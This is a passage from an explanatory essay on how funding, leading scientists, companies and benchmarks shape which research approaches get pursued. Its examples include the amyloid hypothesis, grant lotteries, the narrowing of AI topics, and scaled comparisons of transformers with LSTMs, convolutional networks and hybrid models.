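Newcomers may also stay out of a field because of who leads it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared those fields with similar ones whose leading scientists survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. Many of the additional papers came from outsiders, drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

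A scientist's early death has little to do with whether the field's ideas are good, so this is strong evidence that a leading scientist's presence affects which ideas people pursue. It is weaker evidence against grant panels, because few of these scientists were in a position to block a rival's funding or publication. Outsiders seem mostly to have chosen not to challenge them. The barrier was also temporary, since new work appeared after they died.

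A patron could instead pay scientists to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied NIH calls for proposals on particular topics and estimated how much money it took to attract scientists who had worked on something else. Even a small change of topic required a substantial increase in expected funding. Scientists who switch have to learn new methods, and their record counts for less in the new area. It may therefore be cheaper to keep a small group working on a neglected approach than to rebuild one later. But Myers also found that the scientists who responded to these calls tended to be productive, which may more than cover the extra cost.

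### The amyloid dispute

Alzheimer's research is probably the best-known case in which scientists say the dominance of one idea has kept its rivals from getting funding. In people with the disease, protein fragments called amyloid clump together between nerve cells. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that this build-up starts the disease and leads to tangles of another protein, tau, and to the death of nerve cells. The amyloid hypothesis had good genetic support. Some inherited mutations that affect amyloid production cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and researchers in Iceland later found a rare variant that reduces production and protects against the disease.

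In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the health publication STAT on more than two dozen interviews with scientists who favoured other explanations of Alzheimer's disease, such as infection or inflammation. They said that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had kept them out of leading journals, grants, jobs and conferences for decades. By then many drugs aimed at amyloid had failed in trials. Critics gained another argument in 2024, when *Nature* retracted a prominent 2006 paper on one form of amyloid because of manipulated images, though the genetic evidence for amyloid's role did not depend on that paper.

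Many of the researchers interviewed felt shut out, and their accounts are consistent. But a panel that rejects over 80% of applicants will disappoint many supporters of every theory, including amyloid. Showing bias would require comparing the scores of equally good proposals on amyloid and on its rivals. For the years Li studied, the NIH kept only each application's final score and destroyed the individual reviewers' scores.

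Supporters of the hypothesis can cite drugs that remove amyloid. In a trial of lecanemab, published in 2023, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, those on the drug got worse by 1.21 points, 27% less than the 1.66 points for those on the placebo. A second drug, donanemab, had a similar effect. The US Food and Drug Administration gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. Both can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and doctors disagree over whether patients would notice a difference of less than half a point.

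The trials show that amyloid research was not a dead end, but a modest benefit after thirty years doesn't establish that it deserved so much of the money, because researchers could have missed a better treatment.

Some rivals to the amyloid hypothesis have now been tested in trials. In 1991 Ruth Itzhaki and her colleagues reported finding herpes virus DNA in the brains of elderly people, and Itzhaki spent decades arguing that the virus contributes to Alzheimer's. A herpes drug showed no benefit in a 2025 trial of 120 people with early Alzheimer's. Semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that may reduce inflammation, failed in two much larger trials the same year. But if repeated failures didn't refute the amyloid hypothesis, one failed drug can't refute a rival. The treatment may have come too late or used the wrong drug.

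The herpes trial is the most useful part of the dispute for judging lock-in. It was small and used a cheap existing drug, so a funder could have paid for something like it many years earlier. The delay was avoidable, but nothing in the trial suggests that it harmed patients. To show remediable lock-in, a critic needs both an affordable test that funders refused and a good result when someone finally ran it. The amyloid case has so far provided the refused test but not the good result.

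### Long grants and lotteries

If panels are too cautious about individual projects, a funder could choose people and let them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American foundation, appointed investigators for five years at a time during the period that *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) covers. It usually renewed them at least once, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. The study compared 73 of these investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on shorter NIH project grants.

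The Hughes investigators published nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% for citations, according to estimates that adjust for earlier achievements. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before their appointment. Both results are what one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. They also moved into new subjects more often.

The comparison can't show which feature of the programme mattered, because the investigators also received generous funding and detailed feedback. The institute may also have recognised promise that the statistical adjustment didn't account for. Long grants don't necessarily help neglected approaches either. ARPA gave its favoured AI laboratories stable funding and a great deal of freedom, and nearly all of them worked on symbolic AI. Long grants give scientists more freedom once they have been chosen, but unknown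 scientists still have to get through the selection.

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The case for it depends on how well panels can rank good proposals. Lab Manager's *Researchers Peer Review System for Awarding NIH Grants Is Flawed* describes a study of funded NIH grants by Arturo Casadevall and colleagues, which found very little difference in later citations between the top-ranked projects and those at the 20th percentile. Panels could, however, tell the top 20% from the bottom half. If these findings are right, choosing at random among the top fifth would lose little quality.

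But a lottery limited to the top fifth of proposals would do little for very novel work. If the most novel proposals lose two or three points out of ten, as Boudreau and colleagues estimated, most of them will never reach the lottery. A lottery helps unfamiliar research only if the first screen is lenient or tests for something other than overall merit, such as feasibility and safety. A lenient screen also lets in more weak proposals, so it suits small grants better than large ones.

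Some funders use lotteries to award certain grants. New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots for its small Explorer grants in 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany followed in 2017 and the British Academy in 2022. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't separate proposals near the funding line. In a survey of New Zealand applicants, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer grants, but only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant. The British Academy has reported more applications from ethnic minority researchers.

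Published results on grant lotteries mostly concern fairness, cost and who applies, so their effect on the originality of research remains largely unknown. Lotteries should eventually provide better evidence, because funders can follow the losers as well as the winners. If enough proposals on a neglected approach entered a draw, comparing the two groups would show how funding affects that approach, because chance would have decided which proposals were funded, rather than a panel's view of which were most promising.

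### Proposals written with language models

Applicants have begun to use large language models to write proposals, which could push the proposals towards what panels already fund. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined about 5,700 confidential proposals from two universities and the 131,000 grants that the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded from 2021 to 2025. To detect language model use, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from 2021 and in versions of the 2021 abstracts that a language model had rewritten. Signs of use rose sharply from 2023. Most abstracts showed either almost no signs or signs in about 10–15% of the text.

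They then measured how much each abstract differed in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts by that difference. Awards with heavy use of a language model (at the 75th percentile) ranked about five points lower for distinctiveness at the NSF, and four points lower at the NIH, than those with light use (at the 25th). They compared grants held by the same scientist, so the gap doesn't merely reflect which scientists use these tools.

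A model's bland style doesn't seem to explain the result either. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' average distance from earlier awards barely changed. The proposed research itself therefore seems to have been more conventional. But scientists may use a language model mainly for their routine proposals and write the unusual ones themselves, in which case the model would not have changed their ideas. So Qian and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

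NIH proposals written with heavier use of the tools were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded, but there was no clear difference at the NSF. The NIH grants with heavier use produced about 5% more papers in the first year or two, but not clearly more highly cited ones. Even if the tools do make proposals more conventional, NIH applicants currently have a reason to use them.

The study compares proposals with one another within each year, so it can show that those written with more AI help are closer to recent awards, but not that funded research as a whole has become more alike. Proposals can also move closer to the previous year's awards without becoming more similar to one another. The pull towards familiar research is modest so far, but it could accumulate if applicants keep using models that learned from earlier successful proposals, because each year's awards become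 the standard of comparison for the next.

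## Whether AI research has narrowed, and whether companies caused it

If investors and grant panels favour familiar work strongly enough, researchers should end up studying a smaller range of subjects. Studies of AI and computer science papers find that research has become more concentrated since about 2017. Over a longer period, companies have gained much of the field's talent and most of its computing power, but it is hard to show that this caused the narrowing.

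### How to measure variety

A topic model sorts papers into subjects automatically. It finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, treats each group as a topic, and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic.

The next step is to measure how evenly the papers divide among the topics. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every topic has the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one of many topics has nearly all of them. If x₁ to xₙ are the numbers of papers on n topics, from smallest to largest, the formula is

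G = 2 Σᵢ i·xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

Another common measure, the Herfindahl index, squares each topic's share of the papers and adds up the results. It is also higher when research is more concentrated.

| Papers on each topic | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5, 7, 10, 18 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 4, 6, 10, 20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

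In the last row, someone has written one paper on a new topic and nobody has abandoned an old one. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.18, as if research had narrowed, but the Herfindahl index falls slightly. A rising Gini coefficient can therefore mean that a field has added small new topics, so researchers need to check it against other measures.

### How the mix of topics changed

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) was the first large study to measure whether the field had narrowed. It covered about 110,000 AI papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before peer review. Klinger et al. used a topic model to find 750 topics in these papers, then discarded 193, mostly because they consisted of generic academic phrases.

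They measured how evenly research was divided among topics, and how much the topics differed from one another regardless of size. A third measure combined the two by adding up pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics, where pᵢ is topic i's share of the research and dᵢⱼ is the difference between topics i and j. Evenness and the combined measure rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The share of research on the most popular topics fell until about 2017, then began to rise. This is good evidence that variety stopped growing, but weaker evidence that it fell. The data also end before the boom in large language models.

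The variety of topics grew fastest between 2012 and 2017, while neural networks were displacing their rivals. Both could happen at once because a topic model can count medical imaging and speech recognition as separate topics even if they use the same kind of network. Topic counts are therefore only a loose guide to the range of approaches. The shares of topics tied to particular methods are a closer guide. Topics associated with symbolic AI lost share over the period, and statistical methods other than deep learning lost a little.

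Two larger studies cover the years since, but they look at computer science as a whole. Lu and colleagues examined 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and extracted the ten most distinctive words from each abstract. The Gini coefficient, which measures how concentrated these keywords were, stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 by 2025. It had stayed flat through decades of growth in the field, so the arrival of small new topics is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Citations also became more concentrated, as their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

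*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words in pairs of papers from a collection of 2.5 million. Computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015, well before ChatGPT, though the trend slowed slightly after 2021. Mathematics and physics papers hardly changed, so the narrowing isn't a general trend in science. Part of it may be due to format, because the share of computer science papers with the same seven sections in the same order rose from 1% to 19%, and standard formats accounted for much of an apparent narrowing in biomedicine.

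Computer science can also narrow because more of it is about AI, even if AI research itself stays as varied as before. Lu and colleagues report that AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. The chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI therefore rose from 16% to about 30%, which would make the average pair more alike.

The best recent evidence from within AI is *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords, under 4% of the total. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19%. Meanwhile, the number of other papers nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,100, even though their share of the total fell. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*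 (2026) also suggests a limited shift. It sorted 150 AI topics by how their popularity changed over time and found 45 rising, 71 stable and 34 declining.

### Who moved into AI

Lu and colleagues found that 54% of researchers' moves between fields ended in AI. They labelled each author as working in AI, systems or theory in each year the author published, based on where most of that year's papers fell. They counted a move whenever an author's label changed, which happened 918,862 times.

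The 54% is less dramatic than it sounds, because up to 50% of moves could have ended in AI even if people had entered and left it equally often. The other 46% of moves either left AI or went between systems and theory, so AI gained at least 70,000 people from the other two subfields over 36 years, in a population of 3.7 million. The gain could be much larger if many of those moves were between systems and theory. But the AI label also covers fuzzy logic and automated planning, so a move into AI isn't necessarily a move to neural networks.

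### Do breakthroughs use up ideas?

The study's boldest claim is that each AI breakthrough exhausts its ideas more steeply than the last. Lu and colleagues treat every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. They count an idea as dead once its noun has gone three years without meeting that standard.

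The share of new ideas jumped after the AlexNet image network of 2012 and again after the transformer of 2017, and it declined after each jump. To describe the total number of living ideas, the study fits an S-shaped curve to each period:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the starting level, K is the total growth, r is its speed and t₀ is the year of fastest growth. The actual number later drops below this curve, so from year t_d the study multiplies the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), where r_d is the rate of decline. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. The number also seems to be bending downwards in the current period of large language models.

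The formula has six adjustable quantities, and the period from 2012 to 2017 contains only about six yearly counts. A curve that flexible can pass close to almost any six points, so the good fit is weak evidence for a general cycle. Lu and colleagues consider the years since 2022 too few for a definite conclusion. The latest counts may also be too low. A noun qualifies for 2024 only if ten papers use it in 2025, and Lu and colleagues downloaded their data in December 2025, probably before the database had all of that year's papers.

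Counting nouns is also a rough way to measure new ideas. "Attention" was a common word long before 2017, so the count would miss its new technical meaning, but it would include a fashionable new name for an old method. The pattern was similar when the study counted phrases instead of single nouns, which partly answers this objection. But "exhaustion" here still means a decline in vocabulary, and AI systems improved rapidly during the same years.

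Lu and colleagues also simulated a rule, adopted by some conferences, that people who submit more papers must review more. Five of the 100 simulated scientists submit 20 papers a round on average, and the others submit two. Under the strongest version of the rule, those five scientists' share of reviewing capacity rises from 5% to about 34%, and the accepted papers cluster around their tastes. This narrowing follows almost directly from the assumption that distance from the reviewer's taste counts against a paper 7.5 times as heavily as distance from the author's own expertise, which represents low quality in the model. By contrast, reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' medical school competition gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration rather than a prediction.

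### What companies gained

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured companies' role in AI research in a 2023 article in *Science*. According to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, an announcement from their institute, MIT IDE, they found that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, the three main ingredients of modern AI research.

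| Measure in the *Science* article | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who join companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that come from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that companies, alone or with universities, held the record on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

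Companies' share of papers grew much less than their share of the largest models, so universities still do most of the published research but rarely work at the largest scale. These figures don't measure whether AI research has become less varied.

The gap in computing power has persisted. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

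*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year from 2019 to March 2025, and that of the leading government and university machines by a factor of 1.9. At those rates, companies' advantage doubles about every two years. By 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of the largest company machine, xAI's Colossus.

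More compute doesn't necessarily lead to much more influence, at least among published papers. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) compiled data on the GPUs that authors reported using in papers at three language processing conferences. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU power accounted for 84–90% of all the GPU power but only 27–32% of the citations. Ten times as much GPU power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in citations.

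That result is reassuring for a university group that wants other researchers to read its work. But only 39% of the papers gave enough detail to calculate their GPU power, and frontier labs don't have to publish their largest projects. The study also compared papers on the same topic in the same year, so it couldn't detect the most important effect here, that a shortage of compute might lead researchers to choose a different topic.

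### Are companies narrower?

Klinger and colleagues compared papers that had a company author with papers that didn't. Company research was less varied on all their measures, even in random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Companies specialised in language, vision, recommendation systems and the computing needed for large neural networks. They focused less on symbolic methods, health, and the legal and ethical effects of AI.

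The difference is less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues examined 118 organisations with at least 100 AI papers each, adjusting for how much each one published. On the two measures that account for the size of topics, companies' research was narrower in all six versions of the calculation, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

The sign reversed when the analysis also controlled for every fixed characteristic of each organisation. The reversal means little because being a company is itself a fixed characteristic, which the method can't separate from the others. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on the study, reports that companies' research is still narrower after this adjustment, but the study's 2020 draft doesn't show that.

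Research at some of the largest American universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, also seemed narrower than their size would suggest, though most of these estimates were too uncertain to rank the universities confidently. Smaller universities, many of them outside the United States, covered a wider range. Leading universities might resemble companies because the two collaborate, or because both want to compete on the most prominent problems.

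### Public computing programmes

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers access to shared computers. In the United States, the NSF's ACCESS programme gives out computing time, from small grants that are approved quickly to large ones that researchers compete for. A second programme, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to operate a permanent version.

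The award is small by companies' standards. In *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood notes that Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019 alone, more than 40 times as much. The comparison is imperfect, since the NSF award pays for running a service and DeepMind's budget paid for a whole research laboratory. Even so, a programme of this size could not plausibly let universities match the frontier labs, though it could let them test more ideas at a moderate scale.

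If research keeps narrowing, companies may not be the only patrons responsible, because public programmes can also concentrate resources. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the time on the NSF's shared computers between 2014 and 2023. In the 2025 fiscal year, the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants even though its total funding held steady, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

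### Money, success or benchmarks

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that companies narrowed AI research simply by publishing more of their own narrower work. Klinger and colleagues found that the fifteen most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019. By early 2020 their share had fallen below a fifth because everyone else's output was growing faster, yet the variety of research didn't recover.

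An indirect effect is more plausible. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a later version of Klinger's study, which found that AI papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. Companies also hire university researchers, maintain the most popular software and provide compute to academic partners. Any of these could draw other researchers towards companies' interests. But good work also attracts citations, jobs and partners, so none of this proves that money set the direction. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) notes that several studies found company research expanding while AI research narrowed, but the timing alone doesn't show which caused the other.

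The rival explanation is that neural networks worked so well that money and researchers followed. The sharp rise in keyword concentration began in the year the transformer appeared, and language-model papers surged after ChatGPT's success. Lu and colleagues also found a rise and fall in new ideas in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging molecules that came mainly from academic laboratories. A successful method can therefore produce this pattern without a company behind it. The structural biology results give less support to their claim that the cycle keeps getting stronger, because new ideas rose less after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's later system for predicting protein structures.

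Success and money are hard to separate in AI because Google's money helped produce the transformer, whose success then attracted more money. According to the racing models, researchers could also crowd into the leading line of work even if nobody paid them to prefer it.

Benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare systems, are a third possible cause. Support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other methods faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that Bernard Koch and David Peterson partly blame benchmarks that mainly reward accuracy, which developers of neural networks can reliably raise by making the networks larger. A method that is easier to explain or needs less data gets no credit for it. If publication depends on beating the record, the safest project is a small improvement to the method that already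 holds it.

A funder can narrow research in this way without choosing an approach. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA with making shared tests the norm in AI research, which helped machine learning replace symbolic AI. How DARPA measured progress may have mattered as much as whom it funded.

Benchmarks can also broaden a field by helping an unpopular approach win over sceptics, but only if they measure what that approach does well. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning carried a stigma until it produced striking results on tests such as ImageNet, and that researchers might otherwise have taken many more years to accept it.

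None of these studies can show how much each of the three causes contributed to the narrowing. Klinger and colleagues say they weren't estimating causal effects, and the later studies mostly describe trends. A lottery for time on public computers, like the lotteries some funders use for grants, would show whether access to compute changes which methods people study.

### Convergence as normal science

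The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field normally share a framework and solve the problems it raises. On that view, convergence suggests that a field has found a productive approach. Researchers who share methods can build on one another's results, and fewer waste years on dead ends. The OECD essay concedes that concentration may have made AI research more efficient. Klinger and colleagues add that some of the variety in university research may come from inertia, or from a lack of the skills and equipment needed to use newer methods.

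Lu and colleagues reply that a field can pursue its leading framework and still keep enough variety to build the next one. They are right in principle but don't measure how much variety is enough. Klinger and colleagues suggest looking for the minimum level of activity below which a line of research can't sustain itself. Finding that minimum would be more useful than another index of concentration, because a shrinking share of a growing field can still be a growing number of people. An approach that fell from 2% of the papers at the five conferences in 2017 to 1% in 2025 would have gone from about 49 papers a year to 198. It would have enough researchers to keep its methods in use and train students, though probably not enough compute to test them at the scale of a frontier lab.

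## How rival designs perform when they are given scale

Since 2022, several companies and institutes have trained rivals of the transformer on budgets far larger than most university groups can afford. Their results help settle whether the neglected designs were better. Older recurrent networks did much worse than the transformer, convolutional networks did about as well on images, and models that mix attention with newer recurrent layers mostly did somewhat better.

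### What a fair comparison requires

Language models learn by predicting the next token. Developers measure how well they do this with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. A fair comparison gives each design the same data, compute and tuning effort. Tuning means finding the settings that make training work well, such as how much the model changes after each mistake. Each design needs its own tuning because settings that suit one can ruin another.

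One size of model isn't enough, because the ranking can change as models grow. Researchers therefore train each design at several sizes and fit a curve to the results, usually

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If two designs differ only in B, the same one has the lower loss at every size, so a small test will identify it. If they differ in α or β, which control how fast the loss falls as N and D grow, their loss curves can cross.

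Suppose that after a training run that costs $100, design P's loss is 1.00 above the minimum and design Q's is 1.20 above it. With C times as much compute, P's excess loss falls to 1.00 × C^(−0.10) and Q's to 1.20 × C^(−0.12).

| Cost of the run | P's excess loss | Q's excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| $10,000 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| $1 million | 0.398 | 0.397 |
| $100 million | 0.25 | 0.23 |

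The curves cross where C^0.02 = 1.2, at about 9,100 times the compute of the small run, which costs $910,000. At $100 million, Q is the better choice because it can match P with less than half the compute.

A team with $10,000 could notice that Q's disadvantage had shrunk from 20% to 9% and predict that it would vanish. But if the team's estimate of the difference between the two exponents is off by 0.005, the predicted crossing could be anywhere from about $150,000 to $19 million. Somebody would have to pay for large runs to confirm that the crossing happens.

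In practice, a design that does better than another at small scale can do worse at large scale. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One of the designs was the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by an automated search. At the smallest size, its loss was slightly lower than the standard transformer's, 2.45 against 2.47. At the largest, its loss was higher, 1.55 against 1.49, even though it used about 12% more compute. The standard transformer wasn't the best at every size, but it improved fastest with scale. The Performer, an early linear-attention model, improved by only 2.7% between two of the larger sizes, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer.

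The study trained all ten designs with nearly the same recipe, which came from earlier work on a standard transformer. The designs were therefore not equally well tuned, and some of the rivals might have done better with settings of their own.

### Recurrent networks

Before 2017 most leading language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The usual kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers of up to 29 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for both.

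The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the fitted curves hold at the scale of leading models in 2017, it needed about 77 times as much there. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a field that had stayed with this LSTM would have been about three years behind, and the lag would have been growing.

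The transformer's benefit grew with compute, so the largest developers gained the most from it. Most other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every size, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. For someone training a very small model, better algorithms may have helped less than better chips did over the same decade. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that some methods might do worse than their rivals in small tests but better in large ones, so nobody would discover them without a large budget.

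The 77-fold figure should be treated with some caution because it is extrapolated from tiny models to much larger ones. The researchers found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field had spent years learning how to scale transformers. Path dependence would create this kind of disadvantage. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap, but it grows with every increase in scale, so tuning would have to recover more and more to erase it.

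A redesigned LSTM has done much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer at every compute budget tested, across a range of almost five orders of magnitude. It uses less compute than attention does to combine information from different tokens, which leaves more for the rest of the model. The best xLSTM for a given budget therefore has more parameters than the best transformer.

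The team includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and some members work for NXAI, which develops xLSTMs. They trained both designs with a recipe they had worked out for the xLSTM, so any bias in the tuning probably favoured it. The transformer was a copy of Meta's Llama 2 design from 2023, which lacks some later improvements. The loss averages over all tokens, so it can hide a weakness at a particular task, such as copying an exact name from earlier in the text.

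Still, recurrent designs had some promise. The xLSTM has a larger memory than the original LSTM and can process many tokens at once during training. But it appeared only in 2024, so a lab in 2017 was choosing between the transformer and the original LSTM, and the transformer was the right choice.

The whole study used about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. That would cost roughly $450,000 on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, at $2 an hour per chip, not counting salaries or failed attempts. Many foundations and grant agencies could afford such a test.

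### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across an image. One such network, AlexNet, won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of the following decade. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, began to replace them after 2020. Most researchers believed vision transformers made better use of large budgets.

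*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a convolutional network that combined improvements others had already studied separately and competed well with leading vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger test. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, adapted them to ImageNet, and compared their performance with published results for vision transformers.

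| Model | Design | Initial training (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Vision transformer | about 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Vision transformer | about 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Vision transformer | about 280,000 | 90.45% |

The differences in accuracy between the NFNets, which are convolutional networks, and the vision transformers are negligible. According to Smith and colleagues, many earlier studies had compared vision transformers with an old convolutional network, and the strongest vision transformers had also received far more compute. Their own comparison was also imperfect. Brock, a coauthor, had led the design of the NFNets, which were tuned for the chip used in the test, and the vision transformers had learned from a slightly different set of images.

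Of the cases tested at scale, this one comes closest to first-degree path dependence, in which the options are equally good and history determines which one is adopted. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the vision transformer has one practical advantage, which is that a company already using transformers for text can use similar components for images. That advantage exists partly because transformers had already become dominant in language.

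### State space models and hybrids

In 2024 a team at Nvidia led by Roger Waleffe tested the state space models Mamba and Mamba-2 against a transformer with 8 billion parameters. All the models were trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying from the text and at learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

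Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, made a closer comparison at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. They took Olmo 3, the institute's own transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three out of four attention layers with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. This layer stores its memory in a grid of numbers S, which it updates at each token t as follows:

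Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The vector v is the new content and k is its label. I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the memory unchanged, and α controls how quickly old content fades. The bracketed term multiplies what the memory already holds under label k by 1 − 2β, so the layer can clear an old entry before writing a new one. Because β lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier can also be negative, which lets the layer flip an entry's sign back and forth, as Mamba-2 cannot.

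The memory uses about 1 megabyte per layer however long the text is, while a common kind of full attention layer needs 128 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens.

The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 when both used the same method for handling long texts. The hybrid was worse than the transformer at coding until a later stage of training, and slightly worse on texts of 4,000 tokens. Comparisons from the later stages are less controlled because the hybrid's training data and settings changed somewhat.

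To find out whether the advantage would last, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller versions of both designs under identical conditions. The exponents α and β were statistically indistinguishable, but with both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. To reach the same value of B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as many tokens as the hybrid. The hybrid's coefficient is only 12% lower, but it needs over 40% less data because the loss falls so slowly as data is added.

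The projected advantage at the largest sizes is less certain. At 10²² operations, the hybrid's predicted loss was 0.042 lower, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may be no difference. With 1 billion parameters, a model made only of recurrent layers needed about a fifth more tokens than the transformer to reach a given loss. The study projected that with 70 billion parameters the transformer would need 1.7 times as many tokens as the recurrent model, but it didn't include a model large enough to check this.

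*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026), which looked at individual predictions by Olmo 3 and its hybrid version, helps to explain why the mixture works. The models with attention beat a purely recurrent one at repeating something from earlier in the text, while the hybrid's advantage was clearest on words it couldn't simply copy.

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported similar results at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their hybrid has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. When both designs were trained with the same recipe, the hybrid beat full attention on every task they tried. It also needed up to 75% less memory for earlier tokens and generated text up to six times faster when the text was a million tokens long.

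### A hybrid that failed at scale

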